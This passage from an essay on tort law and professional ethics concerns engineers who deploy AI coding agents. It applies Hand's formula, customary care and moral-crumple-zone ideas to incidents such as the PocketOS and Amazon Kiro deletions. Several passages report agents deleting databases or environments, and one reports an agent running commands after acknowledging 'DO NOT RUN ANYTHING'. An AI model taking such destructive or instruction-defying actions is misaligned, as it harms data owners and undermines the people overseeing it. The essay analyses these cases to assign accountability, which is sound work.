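The engineer could create a narrowly scoped token and keep backups where the agent can't reach them. Together these measures would cost $2,000 a year and cut the risk by 90%. Reasonable care requires both, because they would prevent $18,000 of expected loss.

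She could also ask a colleague to approve every run. At five minutes a run and $100 an hour, this would cost about $8,300 a year. With the token and backups in place, the remaining expected loss is only $2,000 a year, so even a perfect reviewer would cost about four times as much as he saved, and she doesn't owe this precaution. If the data were worth $5 million, the remaining expected loss would be $25,000 a year, and she would owe it.

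| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented if the data is worth $400,000 | Expected loss prevented if the data is worth $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped token and separate backups | $2,000 | $18,000 | $225,000 |
| Approval of every run, added afterwards | $8,300 | At most $2,000 | At most $25,000 |

Even with $5 million at stake, the approvals are worth their cost only if the reviewer catches at least a third of the dangerous runs. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the company would spend $8,300 to prevent about $3,400 of loss. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest that applies Hand's formula to human oversight also concludes that having a person present isn't enough. The engineer would do better to pick out the runs that can change the valuable data. If there are 100 of these, reviewing each one for half an hour would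 cost only $5,000.

The order of the calculations matters too, so an engineer should start with the precaution that prevents the most harm per dollar. A company that considered approvals first would compare their $8,300 cost with the full $20,000, and might have someone approve every run and take no other precautions. It would then pay four times what the token and backups cost, probably for less protection.

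### Numbers nobody has

In practice, the engineer doesn't know P. To be 95% confident that an agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 20,000 runs, she would need about 60,000 runs without a loss. That would take this company 60 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that courts could use an AI system's own risk assessments as evidence of P and L, the probability and size of the loss, where they would otherwise have to speculate. Engineers shouldn't rely much on these estimates, because they can be wrong. The agent at PocketOS, by its own account, had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

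Uncertainty about P is a poor excuse for leaving out cheap precautions, because they don't require an accurate estimate. In the original example, the token and backups are worth $2,000 unless the true chance of disaster is below about 1 in 180,000 per run, a ninth of the engineer's estimate. Uncertainty is a good reason to hesitate over an expensive precaution such as approving every run, which is a closer call because it could become worthwhile if the true chance were just over four times her estimate.

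Another approach is to avoid estimating P. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which a court would ask whether an agent's developer had built in specific features, such as gates that verify constraints. One of its cases involves personal agents that allegedly committed their users to major sponsorship payments. An inspector can check for a gate much more easily than estimate a probability. But whoever writes the list of features still has to decide which ones are worth the burden, and a gate that makes sense for payments may be a nuisance for restaurant bookings.

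Courts also have to avoid rewarding ignorance. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to claim that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact path to it was new or complex. Since developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, Abungu proposes making it easier for injured people to meet the foreseeability requirement. This reasoning applies less well to the engineer, because she didn't design the model. But she decides whether to test the agent and keep logs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also argues that deployers should know about this kind of harm from published incidents.

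The loss, L, can be just as hard to estimate, because some losses, such as a patient's privacy, have no market price. The engineer can instead work out how large the loss would have to be to justify the precautions. With P at 1 in 20,000, the token and backups are worthwhile if the loss is worse than about $44,000. She can know that losing ten years of a clinic's medical records would be worse than that without putting an exact price on them.

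People can also misuse the formula by counting the agent's whole value as B, which is only the burden of the precaution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) anticipates that developers will call agents so useful that even large risks are small in comparison, but a scoped token preserves nearly all of that usefulness. The argument has more force against a demand to give up agents altogether. *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) reports a July statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce that a professional can fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI.

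A company might also count only its own losses. Suppose a tenth of the $400,000 loss would fall on the company and the rest on its customers. Its expected loss is then $2,000 a year, of which the token and backups would prevent $1,800. They cost more than that, so a company that cared only about its own money would do without them. Hand's test doesn't allow this, because L includes the harm to everybody else.

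### Risks to people who gain nothing

Counting everybody's losses doesn't satisfy critics who regard safety as a right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pharmacy's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a patient by sending out the wrong medicine. A precaution that would prevent this costs $15,000 a year. If the pharmacy values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000 and the Hand test doesn't require the precaution. The critic argues as follows:

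1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of grave harm, without their agreement, merely for convenience or to save money.
2. The Hand test permits this whenever the saving is larger than the expected harm.
3. So passing the Hand test isn't enough to justify imposing such a risk.

The objection is strongest on behalf of third parties. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats liability to them separately from liability to people who voluntarily rely on an agent. Someone who uses an agent to save time has accepted some risk in exchange for a benefit, but a patient who has never heard of the pharmacy's agent has not.

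Defenders of the test reply that everyone imposes small risks of death on strangers. The van that delivers the medicine might run over a pedestrian, and the driver doesn't ask pedestrians for permission. A right against every such risk would rule out the van and most other activities. People can therefore only have a right against unreasonable risks, and deciding which risks are unreasonable again means weighing harms against benefits. The patients may also be safer than before, if the clerk who used to do the agent's job made more fatal mistakes than the agent does.

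This reply shows that we have to weigh costs against risks, but not that we should weigh them in dollars. Pedestrians can accept the van partly because they get deliveries too, and partly because drivers are expected to slow down near a school without calculating whether it's worth it. The pharmacy would find it much harder to justify its decision to a patient's family by saying that the precaution cost $5,000 too much.

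It seems best to treat the Hand test as a minimum. An engineer has a duty to take every precaution that passes it. If her agent could kill or seriously injure outsiders, that duty extends to precautions that fail it, unless they would require people to give up something of comparable importance. Courts already have some room to require this. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 1994 Australian case, Burnie Port Authority v General Jones, for the principle that the required care rises with the magnitude of the danger. Some risk will remain, and Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm that reasonable care can't prevent.

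### When a whole trade is careless

Few engineers do calculations like these. Most do roughly what their colleagues do, and may say so in their defence if something goes wrong.

Hand had already considered that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier forecast. The two tugs kept going and missed an evening radio forecast of stronger winds because the only receivers on board were the masters' own and didn't work.

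Only one company in the coastal trade supplied its tugs with radios. Hand wrote that reasonable practice is usually also common practice, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio cost little, was fairly reliable and gave tugs warnings they could not get any other way. The court held the tugs liable for not having one.

The decision in *The T.J. Hooper* is narrower than its reputation suggests. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, so Hand could say that there was no custom to follow and that the careful owners were right. In *Carroll Towing* he also left open whether custom should decide if a bargee had to stay aboard at night.

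Scoped tokens are much like those radios, since they are cheap, available from many providers and used by some engineers but not others. By Hand's reasoning, an engineer who gives an agent control of an entire cloud account can't excuse herself just by showing that her colleagues do it too.

### Why courts defer to doctors

A doctor can use the defence of following custom, which failed for the tugs. In an American malpractice case, the jury generally asks whether the doctor followed a practice that the medical profession accepts, and it may not decide that the practice was unreasonable. This customary care standard also applies to lawyers. A practice can qualify even if only a respectable minority of the profession follows it. Deference to the profession can have limits, though, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an accepted practice must stand up to "logical scrutiny".

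People often assume that doctors earned this treatment through long training, licences and codes of ethics. Choi rejects that explanation in *Software as a Profession* (2020). When courts began to defer to doctors, medicine had little prestige and its practitioners were divided. He argues that deference makes sense for an occupation that meets three conditions:

- Bad outcomes are a normal part of the work, even for people who do it well.
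- Those outcomes come mainly from uncertainty in the field's own knowledge, so experts can reasonably disagree about what to do.
- Society needs the service even in cases where it is likely to fail, such as surgery on very sick patients.

Under these conditions, jurors who see a dead patient may blame a doctor who did nothing wrong. In the 1840s and 1850s, American patients were suing the best-educated and most successful doctors rather than the quacks. If such lawsuits drove good doctors away, the sickest patients would suffer most.

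Hairdressers don't need the same protection because they seldom injure anyone. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, a short version of Choi's argument written for Communications of the ACM, explains why electricians don't get it either. Their work takes skill, but they largely agree on how to do it safely, so when a house catches fire, it is easier to tell which safety principle someone should have followed.

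Courts can also defer less to a profession as its knowledge improves. Choi thinks this has been happening to architects and structural engineers. In a California case about a roof, an architect testified that the rafters should customarily be 24 inches apart, and these were 36 inches apart. The court was more persuaded by a formula for how much load the boards could bear.

### Choi's case for software, and his doubts about AI

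Choi believes that software development meets all three conditions. Any sizable program contains errors despite careful testing, no known method eliminates them, and society depends on software almost everywhere. But American courts have almost always refused to treat developers as professionals.

Choi wants customary care to make developers more accountable. He argues that they have been nearly immune from liability since the 1990s, partly because nobody can say what reasonable coding is. Courts could more easily decide whether a developer had followed customary practice. One of his examples is the vote-reporting app that failed on the night of Iowa's Democratic caucuses in 2020. An inexperienced team had built it in under two months, and nobody had tested it independently. The company's chief executive defended it as "basically a calculator". Under customary care, other developers would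 have to testify about whether competent people release such an app that way. Choi hopes this testimony would push the profession to agree on minimum standards, and that codes such as ACM's would gain legal force where they reflect actual practice.

Deferring to customary care is also risky because it would give much more weight to defences like Boeing's. Boeing said it had followed accepted industry practices in developing the flight-control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Sharma doubts that a new standard of care will reform practice unless the profession also acquires self-governing institutions and a different culture.

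In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi is less sure that the people who train AI models should get the same deference, because he sees less room for judgement in their work. Programmers write every line of an ordinary program for some purpose, whereas a learning algorithm builds a model from data. The modeller chooses the data and some settings, usually from a fairly short list of options known to work, and much of the rest is routine.

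He also thinks AI models are easier to test than ordinary programs. A modeller can hold back some of the data and measure how often the finished model gets it wrong. An ordinary program can fail at any point, so testing a sample of its behaviour reveals little about the rest. If modellers can measure their results and agree on methods, courts may eventually be able to apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care to modellers.

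Choi questions whether AI services are vital or "merely profitable". He compares them to early air travel, on which lawmakers imposed strict liability while it was neither common nor essential, and he favours the same treatment for AI for now.

Parts of this argument are weaker now. Error rates are informative for a model that sorts photographs, but much less so for an agent with a shell, which might do harmless work for 20,000 runs and then delete a database. Choi acknowledges that generated outputs are harder to test. AI services are also in common use now, though that doesn't make all of them essential. Later in 2024, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi himself wrote that customary care was "arguably" a better fit for AI because practices were changing so fast.

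The choice of standard could decide many cases. In a review of *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell, the law professor Rebecca Crootof considers a lawsuit against OpenAI over harms that the company had publicly identified in advance. A jury applying reasonable care could find that OpenAI hadn't done enough to prevent them, while under customary care OpenAI could argue that it did more than most similar companies. Crootof also points out that words like "serious" and "essential" are vague, and that judges choose the standard, so an early mistake could become a precedent that is hard to undo.

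### The engineer who connects the model

Choi writes about people who build software and people who train models. An engineer who connects someone else's model to a live system does neither job in full, and one standard of care may not suit all of her work. Crootof asks whether the choice of standard has to be all or nothing, since courts sometimes apply the ordinary standard even in medicine, for example when a pharmacist misfills a prescription.

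Some of the engineer's decisions resemble a doctor's, such as which model to use, how to word its instructions and when a second model should check the first. Competent engineers disagree about these things, and the evidence changes from month to month. A jury that knew only that a parcel of medicine had gone to the wrong house would struggle to judge these decisions. Customary care seems a sensible standard for them, at least if people badly need the service.

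An engineer deciding what a token may do can read its permissions and use a test system to check whether it can empty a table. She doesn't have to predict what the model will do, just as an electrician can fit a circuit breaker without knowing which kettle will fail. There is also agreement among the security rules that engineers should limit what an agent can reach. Even if a pharmacy is vital, it probably doesn't need an agent that can delete every customer record. Courts should therefore apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care to permissions and backups.

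Customary care would also be difficult to apply to permissions, because it isn't clear whose habits count. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have approved some shell commands in advance, so a court that looked at what engineers do might excuse a great deal. An expert witness might instead describe what careful engineers recommend. Medical cases have the same problem, and critics complain that courts seldom check what doctors do and tend to rely on an expert's account.

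In the worst cases, the two standards would probably give the same result. Choi notes that customary care still allows liability for obviously unacceptable practices, which people can recognise without an expert. One such practice would probably be leaving a token for the whole cloud account in a file the agent can read, with no backup outside that account.

The standards lead to different results in less extreme cases. Suppose a hosting provider's narrowest token can still delete a storage volume, as 0xsikipon reported of Railway's. An engineer who uses it has done what every other careful customer does, and a court that looked only at custom might excuse her when the agent deletes the volume. A court applying reasonable care would also ask whether she could have kept a copy of the data with another provider, and at what cost.

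## How responsibility divides among vendors, employers and individual engineers

A provider that sells no safer token has also contributed to that loss, as perhaps have the company that sold the agent and the manager who wanted it running quickly. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and the person harmed may not get an answer from any of them. This is called the problem of many hands, and it is normal with agents because several companies have made choices before the agent does anything.

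### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers. The other three are the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. By accountability she meant that people who are to blame for a harm step forward and answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated all four barriers for machine learning.

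Every party to an agent deployment can argue that others share responsibility for a harm. The model developer can say that the vendor wrote the agent's standing instructions, the vendor that the customer chose the approval setting, the hosting company that the request carried a valid token, and the engineer that she had no part in training the model. Machine learning adds more parties, because companies build on models that other companies trained, and each of those models is already the work of many people. But Cooper and colleagues think that tracing a harm through all these parties is a solvable technical problem. With an agent, it can be fairly easy if someone kept the logs.

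Model developers and tool vendors benefit most from the excuse that bugs are inevitable. Suppose a system detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its makers can dismiss each mistake as part of the expected 6%, even though someone decided that 6% was acceptable. A vendor could say the same of an agent that misbehaves in 1% of its tasks. The excuse is weaker for the engineer, who can plan for a known error rate, and it no longer holds for anyone once programmers have tools that catch the errors.

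Anyone can blame the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but intended nothing. According to Leib, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the PocketOS deletion as the work of a "rogue customer AI", which blames both the software and the customer. But he also admitted in the same statement that the part of Railway's API the agent used had lacked the usual delay.

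Companies that sell a product can excuse themselves through ownership without liability, which means claiming strong rights over the product while disclaiming the harm it does, typically in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues describe a newer variant, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a company gives people an unclear or misleading interface and then accuses them of misusing the product. Their example is Tesla's Autopilot. Engineers have reason to worry about this variant because they are the vendor's users.

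All these excuses work best when nobody has decided beforehand who will be accountable. Cooper and colleagues borrow the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability needs a particular person or body with a duty to explain, and a forum that can question them and perhaps impose a penalty. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language model applications, states that deployments "routinely lack a named accountable actor". An employer could easily name one by recording who answers for each connection between an agent and a live system, and to whom.

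### Responsibility that doesn't shrink

In March 2010, a group of people interested in computer ethics began a short document known as "The Rules", which takes on the problem of many hands directly. By late 2012, more than 50 people from nine countries had signed it. It doesn't belong to any association, and users can sign it as well as professionals. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, reproduce the five rules, which say roughly this:

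1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use it.
2. Shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". A person's responsibility doesn't shrink simply because more people become involved. It includes answering for the artifact's effects, to the degree that this person could reasonably foresee them.
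3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
4. People can do any of these things responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take account of the wider system around the artifact, which includes people, customs and laws as well as machines.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, explicitly or implicitly.

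Under Rule 2, a party's share of the blame does not shrink when others are also responsible, though people often assume it does. Suppose three safeguards stand between an agent and a customer's data: the vendor's check on dangerous commands, the engineer's limits on the access token and the provider's undo period. Each independently misses one dangerous request in ten, so one in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three parties omit their safeguards and the data is lost, any one of them could have prevented 90% of such losses alone. Their contributions add up to 270%, and there is no sensible way to scale them down to 100%.

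Under the Rules, people are responsible for an artifact only if they designed, developed, deployed or knowingly used it, and only for effects they could reasonably foresee. Without these limits, everyone would be responsible for everything, which would be about as useful as making nobody responsible. If a coding agent deletes a database, the company that sells the agent has a lot to answer for, while a volunteer who wrote a small text-formatting library used in the agent has very little.

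Responsibility has to depend on control as well as foresight, as it does in most accounts of blame. A support worker at a tool vendor who reads complaints all day may foresee the next deletion better than the chief executive, yet be unable to change any default setting. If responsibility grew with foresight alone, workers like this would carry far too much of it.

Under Rule 2, an engineer who has confirmed that her provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours can still reasonably do less to guard against accidental deletion. The word "simply" in the rule leaves room for this, because her duty changes with the provider's actual precaution, not just the provider's presence. Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected," but an engineer who only assumes that somebody else has dealt with the problem keeps her full duty.

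Three parties can each deserve serious blame for the same $400,000 loss, but the victim should receive $400,000 only once, so someone has to decide how much each party pays.

### The argument over PocketOS

Crane published his account as an accusation against his suppliers. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that advertises safeguards, or invites customers to connect agents to its service, must make the product as safe as it implies or clearly warn them that it isn't.
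2. Cursor and Railway did neither.
3. PocketOS used both products sensibly and could not have known about the danger.
4. So the responsibility belongs to Cursor and Railway.

Crane has decent evidence for the second premise. Cursor's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands capable of destroying production environments, and Cursor marketed a Plan Mode in which the agent could only read until a person approved its plan. In December 2025, by Crane's account, a Cursor team member admitted to a critical bug in that mode. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent had acknowledged the instruction and then run more commands. Railway stored backups where deleting a volume also appeared to delete them, and the day before the PocketOS deletion it was promoting a service for connecting AI agents to its platform.

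Crane goes too far on that last point. He writes that the new service used the same unrestricted permissions as his own token, but Abdelwahab says the service issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on the customer's disk and lets the customer choose which projects an agent can reach. In any case, the deletion didn't go through that service.

Critics mostly attacked the third premise. The Daily WTF, a website that collects stories of programming disasters, replied to Crane's list of failures that "It's also a PocketOS failure." Its writer tried creating a Railway token and agreed that the process offered no warning and no fine-grained permissions, but he saw this as a reason to guard the token closely. He thinks anyone who creates a credential should first find out what it allows. He also doubts that Railway's API should have asked for confirmation, since most cloud providers treat a valid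 credential as proof that the customer intends the action.

The Daily WTF's writer makes two other points that are hard to answer. The three-month-old backup suggests that PocketOS once kept copies outside Railway's system and then stopped. Crane lists earlier disasters with Cursor as evidence against the vendor, but the list is also evidence that a customer could have known about the risk. The incidents were public, even if Crane compiled the list only afterwards.

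Some of the criticism is less careful. The Daily WTF assumes that the token was in source control, the shared record of a program's code, but Crane says only that it was in an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab says it was on the user's machine. The Daily WTF also suggests that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's protections, though nobody has established this. Like Crane, it describes the agent's behaviour confidently but gives no facts about the approval setting.

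The most popular verdict, quoted in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026), was a post on X that called Crane's account "both a scathing indictment of AI and also 100% this guy's fault". Under Rule 2, blame isn't a fixed sum, so the post exaggerates but doesn't contradict itself. Crane is to blame for leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach and for keeping no recent backup elsewhere. Railway is to blame for providing no way to undo the deletion and for using the name "backups" for copies that customers appeared to lose along with the original. The documentation did mention this, but the name was still likely to mislead, which the rule against implicit deception is meant to prevent. Cursor is harder to judge without knowing the approval setting, though a company that advertises guardrails against destroying production should expect customers to rely on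 them.

So the first two premises are mostly right, the third is wrong, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Crane's complaints about Railway would have been just as valid if he had also blamed his own company, and more people might have listened. To his credit, he helped with the repairs and published a detailed timeline even though he refused the blame.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who lost years of course data, reacted differently from Crane. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that a small setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to treat his live website as something to clean up. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both prepare and carry out the changes. He could act on that diagnosis the same day, while Crane had to wait for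 two other companies to act on most of his.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Crane and Grigorev ran their own projects. An employee has less control over which tools her employer adopts, how fast the work must go and who checks it, but her name may still be the one in the log.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish adds that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

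One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the clogged pipe that started the trouble had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public heard mainly about them.

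#### The Uber test car

Elish opens with a case that was still unresolved when she wrote. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel, was supposed to take over in an emergency. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, explains that the car had detected Herzberg but neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

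The details of the case complicate its use as an example of a crumple zone. *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment*, by Riess and Sottile, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found Vasquez had been watching television on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the main cause of the crash. Watching the road was her only job, and she could brake. The NTSB also thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

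The same investigators also sharply criticized Uber. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It also did little to check whether its operators were paying attention, though people who monitor a machine that nearly always works are known to lose focus. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

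Elish's idea implies that the operator gets too much blame and that everyone else gets too little. Only the second claim is clearly right here. Vasquez had control and, on the NTSB's account, neglected it, so some blame was fair. But her neglect did not reduce Uber's responsibility for designing a job that people do badly. Blame is not a fixed sum, so Uber could deserve more of it even though Vasquez deserved some.

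The same distinction applies to agents. An employee who spends the day approving an agent's commands has a job much like Vasquez's, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study did that job badly. A company that relies on those approvals and then blames whoever clicked "yes" is using that person as a crumple zone. The engineer who set the agent's permissions, however, didn't have to decide in a split second. She had time to check the token's permissions twice, so being the nearest person doesn't by itself make her a crumple zone.

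#### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business went down in a region of mainland China. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that was based on four people familiar with the matter and summarised by GeekWire. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

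Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption had affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending and that no customers had asked about it. It added that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also denied that a second outage had affected its cloud business, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that the far larger cloud outage of October 2025 had nothing to do with AI coding tools.

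Both explanations of the December outage can be true. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent chose to delete the environment, and it could do so only because its permissions were too broad. Amazon is correct that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but this doesn't show that a person would have.

"User error" also suggests that one employee made a mistake. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had operator-level access and that Amazon didn't require peer review until after the incidents. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added. If a second person should have reviewed such access all along, the company was at fault for not requiring it, no matter who set up the role.

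A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the Financial Times discovered that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting for which the document was prepared. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

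This time Amazon went further and conceded that its own systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". That explanation is much more useful than "user error" alone, because the company can work out from it what to repair. There's also no sign that Amazon publicly named or punished any engineer in either case, so neither is a full crumple zone. Still, the public learned more about an unnamed user's mistake than about the decisions that let it do so much damage.

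An employer who urges engineers to use a tool before working out how to use it safely shares the blame for the mistakes they make with it. Amazon had been pushing its engineers to use AI tools, and Roytburg cites CNBC's report that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, admitted to staff that best practices and safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. Amazon also laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October and January, though there is no proof that the layoffs caused any outage.

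Fortune (2026) reported that Treadwell planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. Such a rule could do a lot of good, or it could simply shift blame to senior engineers who don't control what they approve, for example because they have ten minutes to approve 40 changes and a manager who dislikes refusals. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that writers on human oversight rarely specify who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

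### Whether orders excuse

An employee who knew exactly what she was doing may still say that her employer told her to do it. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped develop the software the company used to cheat on diesel emissions tests, was in roughly that position. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and his lawyer portrayed him as a loyal employee rather than a mastermind. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, more than the prosecutors had requested.

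Two years earlier, Volkswagen's chief in the United States had told Congress that the software was the work of a couple of engineers. Liang might have become a crumple zone, although a guilty one, if the blame had stopped there. But the company pleaded guilty in March 2017, and in December a manager, Oliver Schmidt, was sentenced to seven years in prison. Liang's superiors were more responsible than he was, but he was still responsible for his own part.

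Orders excuse people who can't know what their work will do or aren't free to refuse it. That covers a junior engineer who creates a token because a manager says it's read-only and who has no way to check, as well as someone who acts under a serious threat. Liang knew what the software was for and could have refused to work on it, though refusing might have ended his career at Volkswagen. That risk is a reason to judge him less harshly than someone who had nothing to lose, but it doesn't excuse a deception that put illegal pollution into other people's air for years.

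When a manager orders an engineer to give an agent broad access, usually nobody intends any harm and the order is legal. Managers are also entitled to take risks with their own business. If the agent could destroy only the company's sales forecasts, and the manager understands and accepts that risk, an engineer who has explained the danger can comply with a fairly clear conscience. But if the agent works for a pharmacy, a mistake could send medicine to the wrong house, and the manager can't accept that risk on behalf of patients who know nothing about it. The engineer shouldn't treat "I take full responsibility" as settling the matter, because she is still responsible too.

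An engineer whose manager insists on giving a language model write access is still responsible for the choices the order leaves to her, such as whether to keep the access token in a plain text file.

### What an engineer owes when overruled

Suppose the pharmacy's engineer proposes the limited tool, which can change one address at a time, but her manager insists on full write access by Monday.

She should first object in terms that the manager can act on. For example, she could say, "In testing, an email from a stranger made the agent change another patient's address, and the limited tool would take me two more days." The manager can then weigh a specific risk against a specific delay, whereas a general warning that agents are risky is easy to dismiss. If the manager doesn't understand the risk or doesn't have the authority to accept it, she should take the objection to someone who does.

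She should also record her objection in an email or the team's work tracker. This protects her, but more importantly, it forces somebody to make a decision and preserves her knowledge of the danger for the next engineer. Recording the objection doesn't discharge her duty, because a patient could still get the wrong tablets.

If the danger to outsiders is serious and the manager won't reduce it, the engineer should refuse to make the connection, even if a colleague would make it instead. Refusing may not prevent the connection, but the manager will have to ask a second person, who will want to know why the first one said no. The colleague's willingness also doesn't excuse the engineer. If it did, her willingness would excuse the colleague too, and nobody would be to blame for something that both of them did or would have done.

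Reporting the danger outside the company is the most drastic option, and the codes of ethics tell engineers to use it with care. The philosopher Richard De George proposed a demanding test after studying the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. He set five conditions:

1. The product threatens serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The engineer has told her immediate superior about it.
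3. If that failed, she has exhausted the other channels inside the company.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will prevent the harm.

If the first three conditions hold, she is permitted to blow the whistle, and if all five hold, she is obliged to. The pharmacy's engineer could meet all five if she has kept her test results and a regulator can act on them. De George's test seems too slow for her case, since exhausting every internal channel may take months and the agent goes live on Monday. It also gives her no more reason to speak than it gives a colleague who saw the same results but never worked on the agent. Another philosopher, Michael Davis, bases the duty on complicity. In his view, she must speak up because her own work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. This explanation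 works fairly well for an engineer who has already created the token.

#### What protects her

The law protects only some of these actions. Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Federal law protects only particular kinds of reports, such as those about securities fraud or workplace safety. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, including to a superior, and those who refuse to take part in one. An engineer there who says that an agent breaks medical privacy rules has a much stronger claim to protection than one who says that it's a bad idea.

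In the New Jersey case *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), a doctor objected to developing a drug that contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She resigned after the company took her off the project, and sued. The state's supreme court accepted that employers may not dismiss people for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code of ethics can sometimes express one. But it ruled against her because the dispute was a difference of medical opinion. An engineer who cites the ACM Code against her manager's view of an acceptable risk could easily lose in the same way.

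Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 gives broader protection. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law, provided she reports it in the right way. The European Union's 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields including product safety, data protection and network security. None of these laws makes whistleblowing safe, because an engineer who wins her case may still have spent two years without the job.

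#### How much power engineers have

A duty to object achieves little if objections never succeed. David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21, across five continents, for *It's about power* (2023). Participants described ethical concerns that ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Their insecurity and their employers' incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. The researchers conclude that engineers need more power, including collective power, to act on ethical issues, because training them to notice those issues isn't enough.

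The participants weren't a random sample, and people with an unresolved grievance may be more eager to discuss ethics, so we can't use the study to estimate how often objections fail. It also predates the general use of agents. But it gives some reason to doubt that responsibility can rest mainly on individuals who are brave enough to speak up.

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and the anthropologist Dawn Nafus also interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines fell outside their power, abilities or job. They worked on one module and tended to see its possible harms as the responsibility of people earlier or later in the supply chain. They weren't necessarily making excuses, since dividing work into modules often does leave each person with a view of only one part. Someone therefore needs the job of examining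 how the parts connect.

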